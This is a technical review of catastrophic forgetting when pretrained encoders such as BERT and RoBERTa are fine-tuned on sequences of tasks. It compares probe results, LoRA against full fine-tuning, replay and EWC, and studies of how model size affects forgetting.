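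Such losses do little harm to later tasks. Right after learning each new task, RoBERTa scored only about one point lower on it than it would have from a fresh start, and it had the highest accuracy of the four models in every task order. Grammar probes may be a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 pretrained models and found that syntactic probe scores do not explain how well the models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

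### CoLA first or CoLA last

Order 2, which starts with CoLA, has the lowest GD for every model except DistilBERT and the lowest syntactic loss for BERT and ALBERT. Luo, Yang and colleagues conclude that training on a general linguistic task first reduces the loss of general knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

GD leaves out the first task, so in Order 2 it leaves out CoLA. ALBERT learned CoLA 6.5 points less well when it came last, in Order 1, and this accounts for most of the gap between its GD of 3.12 in Order 1 and 0.76 in Order 2. On Yelp and MNLI, the two tasks that both orders count, ALBERT averages 1.4 points in Order 1 and 1.2 in Order 2. The other models benefit somewhat more from Order 2 on these two tasks, but mainly on MNLI, which follows one task in Order 2 and two in Order 1.

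SynF averages over all stages, so an early gain raises it. In BERT, starting with CoLA raised all seven probe scores above those of the pretrained encoder. The scores then fell with each further task and ended mostly below the starting point. In Order 1, Yahoo and Yelp lowered all seven scores, and CoLA at the end restored much of the loss. Scores on the tests for swapped words and tree depth finished above those of the pretrained encoder. Finishing with CoLA might therefore be better if the goal is a good encoder at the end of the sequence.

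CoLA also resembles the swapped-words probe, since swapping two words usually makes a sentence unacceptable. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* reports that training BERT on CoLA raised this probe's score in the upper layers by 4.7 points when the probe read the first token's vector, but by only 1.5 points when it read the average over all tokens. Much of the gain probably comes from a better summary of the sentence in the first token's vector, not from new grammatical knowledge.

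### Remedies that protect different things

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested three remedies on BERT. Replay raised final average accuracy from about 50% to 68%, but the encoder lost more syntactic and semantic information than under plain fine-tuning and learned later tasks less well. In Order 1, GD was 0.67 under plain fine-tuning and 1.60 with replay. Replaying old tasks evidently doesn't protect abilities that those tasks don't need.

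A second method, learning without forgetting, penalises the distance between the vectors that the current and previous encoders produce for the same new text. It preserved linguistic knowledge best, and probe scores sometimes exceeded those of the pretrained encoder, but it restricted learning, which raised GD. DER++, the extended form of replay, gave the highest final accuracy and the lowest GD, and it lost less syntactic knowledge than plain replay.

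Replaying pretraining text during fine-tuning could protect pretrained abilities directly. *Forgetting in Language Models* fine-tuned a generative model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write hardware code. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Training on similar text from another model's pretraining data without that penalty made the drop worse. BERT would be easy to test in this way, because its pretraining text came from books and Wikipedia.

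### Putting the old layers back

Two earlier studies examined how a single round of fine-tuning affects pretrained abilities. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) examines why BERT-large sometimes fails to learn a small task at all, a failure other researchers had attributed to catastrophic forgetting.

They fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE, about 2,500 sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They picked three successful runs and three failed ones, where a failed run was no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. They then restored the pretrained weights in the top layer, the top two layers, and so on up to all 24, and measured each time how well the network filled in blanks in Wikipedia text. Restoring about ten layers was often enough to recover the original ability, so the lower fourteen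 had kept what the pretraining task required.

Both failed and successful runs lost language knowledge in the top layers, but the successful runs lost much less. The failed models did not learn the new task either, as their training error on RTE stayed at chance. Mosbach and colleagues found that the training signal almost vanished in the lower layers of these models, while the top layers kept changing. They conclude that the failed optimisation caused the forgetting, rather than the forgetting causing the failure.

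Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning BERT mainly affects the top layers and does not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic phenomena, although training on grammatical parsing changed most of the network. BERT's probe scores in the 2023 sequences likewise changed mainly from the sixth layer upwards.

### Forgotten facts

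Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, tested knowledge of facts instead of grammar. They asked BERT-base to fill in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ...", and counted a fact as known if the model's first guess was right. They fitted a new word-predicting output to each of the twelve layers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if BERT could answer correctly from at least one layer before fine-tuning and from none afterwards. The shares below are proportions of the facts BERT knew before fine-tuning, averaged over four collections of facts. The last column is the error in filling blanks in Wikipedia text, which was 2.12 before fine-tuning.

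| Fine-tuning task | Facts forgotten | Facts gained | Fill-in-the-blank error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 55% | 16% | 2.93 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 53% | 19% | 2.78 |
| Ranking web passages, MS MARCO | 35% | 17% | 2.06 |
| Filling blanks, MS MARCO | 42% | 31% | 1.93 |
| Filling blanks, SQuAD | 24% | 22% | 1.76 |

The averages are rough because they weight every collection equally, though the collections range from 305 to 34,017 facts. Still, BERT loses a far larger share of facts in one round of fine-tuning than the 5% it loses on grammar probes over a whole sequence. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the ranking model forgets less than the question-answering models because judging a passage's relevance requires knowing how things are related.

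They also asked whether catastrophic forgetting explains the losses. They use the term to mean that a model loses its pretraining skill, filling in blanks, and so can no longer express facts it still stores. This may partly explain the losses in the question-answering models. But the last two models in the table fill in blanks better than the original BERT and still lost 24% and 42% of its facts, so forgetting in this sense doesn't explain the differences between models. Under the usual, broader definition, the lost facts are themselves an example of catastrophic forgetting.

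Wallat and colleagues suspect that BERT has limited room for facts. To test this, they trained it on the four collections of facts in turn. After one pass, it answered only 11% of the first collection and 36% of the last. After ten passes over short sentences that each stated one fact, it answered 87% to 99% of every collection, but its fill-in-the-blank error rose by 156%. Limited room is a doubtful explanation, because about 52,000 facts are few for 110 million weights. The collections came in a fixed order, so ordinary interference between them could produce the same result.

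### Why RoBERTa loses more than BERT

In the probe results, RoBERTa dropped by an average of 2.0 points on the five classification tasks, compared with 2.8 for BERT-base, but its loss on the syntactic tests was more than three times as large as BERT's. This could happen if RoBERTa repurposes more of its upper layers for each new task.

The best evidence for this comes from *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), in which Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on one GLUE task at a time and probed every layer for parts of speech and phrase boundaries. On most tasks, BERT kept this information intact up to the ninth layer. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose it at the fifth, and accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Yet the best layer of each fine-tuned model stayed within 2% of its original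 score. The syntactic measure in the 2023 study uses only the last layer, so it would show a large loss even if a lower layer had kept nearly everything.

XLNet shows the same reversal more strongly. It lost the least on the five classification tasks, but *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found it more prone than BERT or ELECTRA to losing linguistic knowledge in its final layers. An encoder that overwrites linguistic knowledge in its upper layers to learn new tasks may also store those tasks in a form that survives later fine-tuning. This is a guess from a handful of models, and nobody has measured both kinds of loss in the same runs.

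The first token is a less convincing explanation for RoBERTa's larger loss. RoBERTa was pretrained without the next-sentence task, so fine-tuning might overwrite this token's vector more easily. But in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, RoBERTa also lost more than BERT when the probe read the average of all tokens. After training on movie-review sentiment, the swapped-words score in the upper layers fell by 4.9 points in RoBERTa and 3.2 in BERT. *DeCLUTR* (2020) also found that the first-token vectors of BERT and ALBERT were no better than RoBERTa's on a standard set of sentence tests.

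RoBERTa's longer pretraining could matter too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small generative models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added fixed-size random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. RoBERTa trained on ten times as much text as BERT, so the same update may damage it more. However, Springer and colleagues did not test encoders, and extra text can't explain why DistilBERT and ALBERT lose about as much as RoBERTa.

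Durrani and colleagues think BERT is protected because it stores linguistic information more redundantly. They trained a part-of-speech classifier on the 5% of each network's units that carried the least information about part of speech. Before sentiment training, it scored about 95% on both BERT and RoBERTa. Afterward, it scored 94.2% on BERT and 60.4% on RoBERTa. DistilBERT learned to imitate BERT but doesn't seem to have inherited this protection. It has only six layers, so its last layer has fewer layers beneath it to absorb the changes.

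## Four GLUE tasks: full fine-tuning against mostly frozen encoders

Fine-tuning damages mainly the upper layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and one way to limit forgetting is to change very little of the network. Pandey (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* by training BERT-base on four GLUE tasks in turn, once updating all its weights and once freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small set of added ones. Forgetting averaged 19.9 points in the first version and 0.6 in the second. However, the accuracy figures suggest that the second model forgot little mainly because it had learned little.

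### A correction with few weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheap way to fine-tune very large models. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W* with subscript 0 fixed and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Each attention matrix in BERT-base is 768 × 768. *B* is 768 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 768, where *r* is the rank, and the constant α scales the correction. At rank 8, the correction has 12,288 weights, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix, and it can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model, and *A* gets no gradient until *B* has changed.

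Pandey added rank-8 corrections to two matrices in each of the twelve layers. The corrections and the output layer have 296,450 trainable weights in total, about 0.3% of the network.

### Forgetting and accuracy

The model trained on four two-class tasks in the order RTE (does one sentence follow from another), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English) and SST-2 (is a film-review sentence positive). It made three passes over each training set at a learning rate of 0.00002, with SST-2 cut to 2,000 examples. Forgetting is the average drop in observed accuracy on the earlier tasks, as in Mehta and colleagues' runs.

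The last column below, which is not in the paper, adds the forgotten points back to the final accuracy to give the average accuracy on each task just after the model had trained on it. The third method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to important weights and is shown at the strongest of the three settings tried.

| Model and method | Runs | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy | Accuracy just after each task |
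|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, full fine-tuning | 5 | 19.9 ± 4.8 | 64.5 | 79 |
| BERT-base, LoRA | 5 | 0.6 ± 1.4 | 59.5 | 60 |
| BERT-base, EWC | 3 | 15.5 ± 1.4 | 67.0 | 79 |
| RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning | 3 | 24.2 ± 2.2 | 64.8 | 83 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | 3 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 59.3 | 61 |

With full fine-tuning, BERT lost 23.7 points on MRPC, 21.4 on CoLA and 14.4 on RTE. With LoRA, it lost 3.3 points on RTE and almost nothing on MRPC, and it gained slightly on CoLA.

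Five runs are few, but enough to show that the two methods differ. Full fine-tuning lost at least 12.1 points in every run, while LoRA never lost more than 2.1. Pandey also rightly excluded earlier runs that used only 200 test examples.

### Little learned, little to forget

A baseline that always gives the more common answer would score 52.7% on RTE, 68.4% on MRPC, 69.1% on CoLA and 50.9% on SST-2, an average of 60.3%, based on the class shares listed in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The BERT model with LoRA does no better on average, scoring about 60% just after training on each task and 59.5% at the end. The paper gives no accuracies by task, so the model may have learned a little on one task and done worse than the baseline on another.

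The fully fine-tuned model learned the tasks, then lost nearly all of what it had learned. It almost certainly scored above 68% on SST-2, the last task it trained on. If so, it must have averaged less on the three earlier tasks than the 63.4% it would get by always giving the same answer on each. Its five-point lead over LoRA in final accuracy therefore comes from SST-2. EWC had the highest final accuracy of the three methods, although it forgot far more than LoRA by the study's main measure.

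The training settings probably explain why LoRA learned so little. Pandey gave both methods the same learning rate and the same three passes. Hu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA at 0.0004 to 0.0005, at least twenty times higher, and made 30 to 80 passes over these four data sets. They reached 86.6% on RTE, 89.7% on MRPC and 95.1% on SST-2, so a correction with 0.3 million weights is big enough for the tasks. (For RTE and MRPC they started from a correction already trained on MNLI, which helped.)

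The optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. Training on RTE takes about 470 updates, so no weight could move much more than 0.01. Changes of that size are enough to learn something when 110 million weights move together, but apparently were not with 296,450.

### One output layer for all the tasks?

The paper doesn't state whether each task had its own output layer. The LoRA corrections account for 294,912 of the trainable weights, and the remaining 1,538 are exactly enough for one layer that scores two classes. Four such layers would need 6,152, but a program that swapped in a fresh layer for each task would also report 1,538, so the tasks may or may not have shared a layer.

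The six-task extension makes it more likely that the tasks shared a layer. Pandey added QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) and WNLI, a tiny pronoun-resolution task, and ran BERT with LoRA three times. Average forgetting rose to 5.6 points and final accuracy fell to 53.8%. Nearly all of the forgetting was on MRPC, where accuracy dropped by 35.8 to 37.5 points when training on QNLI began. A model that switched from labeling every MRPC pair as a paraphrase to labeling none as paraphrases would lose 36.8 points, falling from 68.4% to 31.6% accuracy.

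CoLA's labels are just as lopsided, but its predictions can't have flipped too, or the average would be much higher than 5.6. CoLA consists of single sentences, while MRPC and QNLI consist of pairs. Perhaps the model was giving one fixed answer to pairs and another to single sentences, and training on QNLI changed its answer to pairs. Such a flip would have been much less likely if MRPC had a separate output layer that stayed unchanged after training on MRPC.

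When tasks share an output layer, the same class vector stands for "acceptable English" in CoLA and "positive review" in SST-2. Much of the 19.9 points lost under full fine-tuning could come from this conflict rather than from loss in the encoder. Nobody trained new output layers on these models, so the two causes can't be separated.

### The 95% threshold

A further experiment varied how much of BERT-base could train, with three runs per setting. The forgetting figures are in percentage points.

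| What trains | Trainable weights | Share frozen | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two layers | 14.8 million | 86.5% | 14.8 |
| Top layer | 7.7 million | 93.0% | 13.2 |
| Top layer without its attention | 5.3 million | 95.1% | 5.2 |
| Nothing below the classifier | 592,000 | 99.5% | 3.1 |
| LoRA in the top layer | 26,000 | 100.0% | 2.9 |
| LoRA in the top two layers | 51,000 | 100.0% | 2.9 |
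| LoRA in all layers | 296,000 | 99.7% | 2.6 |

Forgetting falls sharply once more than about 95% of the weights are frozen, and Pandey reads this as a sign that freezing protects the earlier tasks, whatever the form of the update. The last four rows support part of this. Freezing without LoRA gives nearly the same forgetting as freezing with it, so the low rank adds little protection.

The evidence for the threshold is a single step in the table, from 13.2 to 5.2 points. That step freezes the attention part of the top layer, about 2.4 million weights, and raises the frozen share past 95%. The drop could come from the share of weights frozen or from which weights were frozen. Every setting froze the network from the bottom up, so no run trains the same number of weights elsewhere. Freezing the top layer's feed-forward part and training its attention would be an easy first check.

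A larger problem is that the table gives no accuracies. The settings that forget least are also the least able to learn at this learning rate, so without their scores just after each task, we can't tell whether they prevented any forgetting.

The differences among the last four rows are too small to mean much. The same LoRA setting led to 2.6 points of forgetting here and 0.6 in the main experiment, which used other random seeds. RTE's development set has only 278 examples, and when Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on RTE 25 times with the standard recipe, accuracy averaged 50.9% (±4.5 points), below the constant-answer baseline.

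### Similar averages for different tasks

Pandey also looked inside the networks, mostly GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and measured the cosine similarity between the average vectors of different tasks. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.999 with a frozen encoder and 0.894 after full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, it was 0.932 with most of the network frozen and 0.638 after full fine-tuning. Unfreezing more layers of GPT-2 lowered the similarity step by step. On this view, freezing preserves a set of features that all the tasks share.

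But a pretrained model's text vectors already lie in a narrow cone, so an unchanged encoder should show high similarity between tasks. High similarity isn't clearly desirable either, since Tao and colleagues attribute forgetting to overlap between old and new tasks. A probe for each old task would be a better test than the distance between averages.

The frozen GPT-2 averaged 67.1% accuracy in that experiment, compared with 70.1% for full fine-tuning. Freezing can work when the encoder already separates the classes, as in the CLINC150 runs that froze it after a brief warm-up. RTE and MRPC depend on comparing two sentences, and a pretrained summary vector captures that comparison poorly.

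### Comparing models that have learned equally well

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the same amount, since they considered it trivial that a model that changes less will forget less. They used Llama-2-7B, a generative model, and first searched for the best learning rate for each method. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

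Whether LoRA or full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting depended on the subject. After training on programming exercises, LoRA with a rank of 256 solved 49.8% of the test problems and full fine-tuning 49.7%, and the LoRA model kept more of its general knowledge and common sense. In the mathematics experiments, full fine-tuning tended to have the better trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that, within LoRA, a linear function of the error on the new task strongly predicted forgetting.

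*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the most direct comparison for encoders. RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in turn, with every version brought to a similar accuracy. Low-rank LoRA forgot more than either full fine-tuning or higher-rank LoRA. The paper links this to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that are absent from the pretrained matrices and accumulate from task to task.

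Biderman and colleagues and *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) report the opposite, that forgetting increases with rank. The results are probably compatible, because at fixed training settings a higher rank lets the model learn more and so forget more, while reaching the same accuracy with a low rank requires larger changes in a few directions. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) finds that rank affects forgetting only when the tasks push the weights in similar directions.

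### Forgetting with the pretrained weights fixed

Freezing an encoder can't protect what a model learns outside it. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one set of LoRA corrections for Mistral-7B, a generative model whose pretrained weights stayed fixed. The tasks were AGNews topic classification, SST-2 sentiment classification and extracting data from short notes, with 512 examples and 32 updates each. The learning rate was 0.0001, five times Pandey's. The table shows accuracy in per cent just after each task and at the end, averaged over two runs.

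| Method | News topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 82.0 → 55.5 | 95.3 → 78.1 |
| EWC on the LoRA weights | 82.0 → 53.9 | 93.8 → 78.1 |
| Blocking updates that raise the loss on old examples | 82.0 → 68.8 | 95.3 → 77.3 |
| OPLoRA, which shields the main directions of the pretrained weights | 85.9 → 74.2 | 93.0 → 70.3 |
| Replay, 10% old examples | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 |

Before any training, Mistral scored 75% on both the news and the sentiment test. LoRA alone left it nearly 20 points worse at news than before training. OPLoRA protected the pretrained directions almost perfectly, but the model still lost 23 points on sentiment because it had learned that skill in the corrections, which were still being trained. These results are rough, since they come from two runs with 64 test examples per task. The number of news stories the model got right fell from 54 to 51 in one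 run and from 51 to 20 in the other.

Ma and colleagues also show that a constraint can hold at every update without preventing forgetting. In another experiment, they stored the gradient of the loss on old questions, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and removed any part of each update that pointed that way. All 8,192 updates met this condition, but Mistral kept about 4% of the old answers it had previously got right.

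The condition only prevents the old loss from rising to first order. If that loss is half the squared distance from its minimum, a step at right angles to the gradient satisfies the condition exactly but moves the model further from the minimum. When the step is *a* times as long as the current distance, the loss grows by a factor of 1 + *a*². A stored gradient makes this worse because its direction becomes wrong after a few steps. Replay recomputes the loss on old examples at the model's current position, so it can move the model back toward the minimum.

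## Tests of size in image models and generative language models

The comparison of six BERT sizes used the same learning rate for every model and scored each one only at the end of the sequence. A model could score poorly because it forgot more, learned less, or was trained with settings that suited another size. Experiments on image networks and text-generating language models control for some of these factors. Most find that larger pretrained models forget less, but how much less depends heavily on what the experimenters kept equal across sizes.

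### Drawing a forgetting frontier

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) ran the most careful of these tests on images, in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained three vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of square patches, and five convolutional networks (ResNets) on ImageNet21k, about 14 million labelled pictures. The smallest transformer has four layers, vectors of 256 numbers and 5.7 million weights. The largest has 86.7 million weights. Like BERT-base, it has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and classifies from the final vector of a special token.

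Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned each network on five classes of CIFAR-10 images (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and then on the other five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), with a separate output layer for each task. More training on the second task raises accuracy there and usually lowers it on the first, so a single pair of scores isn't enough to judge a network. They therefore trained each network on the second task at several learning rates, tested it on both tasks at many points during that training, and plotted each result with one task's accuracy on each axis. The outer edge of these points, called the forgetting frontier, shows the best accuracy the network reached on the second task for any given accuracy on the first.

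For both kinds of network, larger models had a better trade-off between accuracy on the first task and accuracy on the second. The transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and the one with 86.7 million weights lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work on the same kind of sequence, an 18-layer ResNet lost close to 40% without any method to reduce forgetting and about 5% with replay.

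The small transformer lost at least thirteen times as many percentage points of accuracy as the large one, but it had also gained more from fine-tuning. A linear classifier on the frozen pretrained network, which serves as a pretrained reference, scored 76.8% on the first task with the small transformer and 94.9% with the large one. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 95.3% and 99.4%. The small network therefore lost about a third of the 18.5 points it had gained, and the large one at most a ninth of its 4.5. Size still helps by this measure, since the share of the gain lost was at least three times as large in the small network.

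The advantage held in harder settings. On ten tasks of ten classes each, the largest transformer lost 1.8% per task on average and at most 2.9%. The advantage also held when two tasks shared one output layer, as when "aquatic mammal" meant dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. On six other image collections, the best average error over two tasks fell roughly as a power of the number of weights, but the exponent varied. For ResNets on flower species it was −1.53, so ten times the weights cut the error about thirtyfold. For transformers on photographs of house numbers it was −0.31, so ten times the weights only halved the error.

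These sequences are milder tests of forgetting than the ones used for BERT. The second CIFAR-10 task lasted 500 updates, while a BERT encoder on the five text collections can train for 14,400 updates after its first task. The images also resemble those used for pretraining. The size of the losses therefore doesn't apply to text encoders, though the direction of the trend may.

### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

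Larger networks also learned the first task better, which might be the only reason they kept more of it. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets of every size from random weights and stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ones early, so that both had the same accuracy on the first task. The pretrained networks still forgot far less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made almost no difference to the frontier.

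This comparison matches accuracy but not the amount of training. The networks trained from scratch received 15,000 updates per task and the pretrained ones a few hundred, so the pretrained networks stayed much closer to their starting point. The frontier partly compensates for this because it includes results from early in the second task. The comparison includes only ResNets because a mid-sized vision transformer trained from scratch could not exceed 75% accuracy on the first task, while the pretrained version exceeded 98%.

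In *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, Lee (2024) also found no benefit from size in ResNets trained from scratch. The networks learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time without task labels, and replayed examples from a store of 500. Final accuracy fell from 53.6% for a slimmed-down 18-layer network to 37.1% for the standard one, 35.7% for 34 layers and 30.4% for 50 layers. Forgetting did not consistently increase with size, as the 50-layer network forgot most when the data arrived as a stream and least when it arrived task by task. Larger networks gained accuracy more slowly over successive tasks, so their lower final accuracy probably reflects slower learning more than forgetting.

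Every BERT in the size comparison was pretrained, so the relevant result for text encoders is the one in which size helps.

### Lazy and rich training

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason why size might help in some experiments and do nothing in others. They trace the difference to how much a network's internal features change during training. In "lazy" training the features hardly change, and the network learns mostly by recombining the ones it started with. In "rich" training the features change to suit the task, so later tasks do more damage by changing features that earlier tasks rely on.

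Width affects which of the two occurs, depending on how the network scales its output. Consider a network whose last hidden layer has *N* units, where unit *i* computes a value *h* and passes it through a fixed function φ:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma_0 N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi(h_i(x))$$

To change the output by 1, the terms of the sum must change by γ₀*N* in total. If they all move in the same direction, each must change by γ₀, however many units there are. The more common scheme divides the sum by √*N* instead, so each term has to change by 1/√*N*, which is 0.125 for 64 units and 0.031 for 1,024. A wider network in this scheme can learn the same task with smaller changes to each feature, and so trains more lazily.

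Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths from scratch on a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks under both schemes. Forgetting fell with width under the common scheme and stayed about the same under the scheme where features keep changing. The researchers then varied γ₀ directly. When the network trained on all the data at once, more feature learning was always better. On the sequence, average error was lowest at a γ₀ of about 0.1. Above that, forgetting rose steeply and extra width did not help.

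The theory also explains an older disagreement. One group found that wider networks forget less even without pretraining, and another found that this benefit disappears with longer training. Graldi and colleagues reran the second experiment and found that longer training at a reasonably high learning rate takes the network out of the lazy regime. Ramasesh and colleagues trained their from-scratch networks for 15,000 updates, which may have had the same effect.

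Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder at a low learning rate probably resembles lazy training, since many of the needed features already exist. But Graldi and colleagues used plain gradient descent, while the standard recipe for BERT uses the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by up to about the learning rate regardless of width. If all sizes use the same learning rate, a wider BERT has more weights moving per update, so its output can change faster. The theory therefore gives no clear prediction for the BERT comparison.

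### Less overlap between classes

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that larger pretrained networks store different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions. After the first task they compared the internal vectors of classes *A* and *B* using the trace overlap

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^{\top})\,\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^{\top})}}$$

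where Θ with subscript *AB* is the table of products between every vector of class *A* and every vector of class *B*. With a single vector in each class this is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In a 101-layer ResNet, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 when the network was trained from scratch and 0.466 when it was pretrained. Between single vectors, these values would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees. Overlap fell steadily with size in the pretrained networks but showed no clear trend in those trained from scratch. Forgetting followed the same pattern.

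The match is suggestive, but *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which introduced this measure, found that forgetting is greatest at intermediate overlap. A drop in overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 could therefore just as well increase forgetting. The explanation works better for the further decline among pretrained networks, if their overlap is already below the level at which forgetting peaks.

Before fine-tuning, BERT-base's vectors point in nearly the same direction, so their overlap must be close to 1. Training on the first task separates that task's classes, but classes the model hasn't yet trained on may stay close together, whatever the encoder's size.

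### The pretraining task itself

The same networks were much worse at keeping what they had learned in pretraining. The table shows their percentage accuracy on ImageNet21k before and after fine-tuning on one of two other datasets.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Before | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle transformer | 19.6 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
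| Largest transformer | 86.7 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet, 26 layers | 14.0 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet, 200 layers | 62.6 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

Larger image models also forget less. After training on CIFAR-10, the largest transformer kept 90% of its original accuracy and the smallest kept 68%. But the 200-layer ResNet, which hardly forgets one CIFAR-10 task while learning another, lost nearly all its accuracy after training on house numbers. Some of this forgetting probably comes from misalignment between the network and its old output layer, as in BERT, but nobody fitted new output layers to check.

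The transformers kept far more than the ResNets, so network design mattered at least as much as size. The losses resemble those in BERT's knowledge of grammar and facts.

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on GPT-style language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on film reviews for 1,500 updates and then on Wikipedia for 10,000, and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. The best joint accuracy on the two kinds of text improved with size. However, larger language models predict text better even before fine-tuning, and the researchers did not equalize the starting points as in the ResNet comparison, so the improvement may have little to do with forgetting.

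### Spare capacity

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues) reports a more controlled test for language models. It starts from the idea that a network can store only a limited amount, which earlier work puts at two to four bits per weight for transformers. Training that makes the best use of computing time uses about 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use as many as 60,000. A model trained that long could be nearly full, and would then have to overwrite something to learn anything new.

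In their simplest demonstration, two models with 6 million weights learned English and then Spanish. One had read 20 tokens per weight in pretraining and the other 17,000. Both were trained on Spanish with the penalty on changed predictions that also protected Llama's general knowledge. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two.

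They then separated the two factors:

- Size stayed at 6 million weights while the length of pretraining varied. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting.
- Size varied while pretraining continued until every model reached the same error on the original text. Larger models forgot less.

In both cases fine-tuning continued to a fixed error on the new text, so every model that reached it had learned the new material equally well. The BERT comparison did not control for the starting point or the amount learned. Larger models kept their advantage when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose models on mathematical text, with and without the penalty.

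A small model must read far more text than a large one to reach the same starting error, so the smaller models in the second comparison also had the most pretraining tokens per weight. The capacity account requires this, but it means that the comparison can't show whether size has any effect beyond the unused capacity it leaves. Marek and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred capacity from size and pretraining error without measuring the stored information, and that most of their models had no more than 46 million weights.

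Unlike Marek and colleagues, Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting. A vision transformer forgot less after 250,000 pretraining updates than after 50,000, and they saw no case where more pretraining hurt. But Ramasesh and colleagues measured forgetting of a task learned after pretraining, while Marek and colleagues measured forgetting of the pretraining material. A model pretrained for longer may retain later tasks better because its features already suit them, yet still risk losing more of its original knowledge. The vision transformer may also have been far from its capacity.

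The capacity idea may explain why the two smallest BERTs lost so much more than the rest. All sizes learned from the same kind of text, about 3.3 billion words for BERT-base. Counting each word once, that is 750 words per weight for BERT-tiny, 30 for BERT-base and 10 for BERT-large. RoBERTa is a partial check because it was pretrained for much longer. It lost less than BERT-base on the five classification tasks but more on the grammar tests. This fits the distinction between later tasks and pretrained abilities, but RoBERTa's pretraining differed in other ways too.

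In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model trained on a mixture of tasks to explain how extra room could protect old material. An encoder of width *N* has room for *N* features, and training fills it with the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is how often its task appears multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose the common tasks have features with usefulness 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. A rare task appears 1% of the time and has a feature of importance 5, so that feature's usefulness is 0.05. An encoder with room for three features drops the rare task's feature, while one with room for four keeps it.

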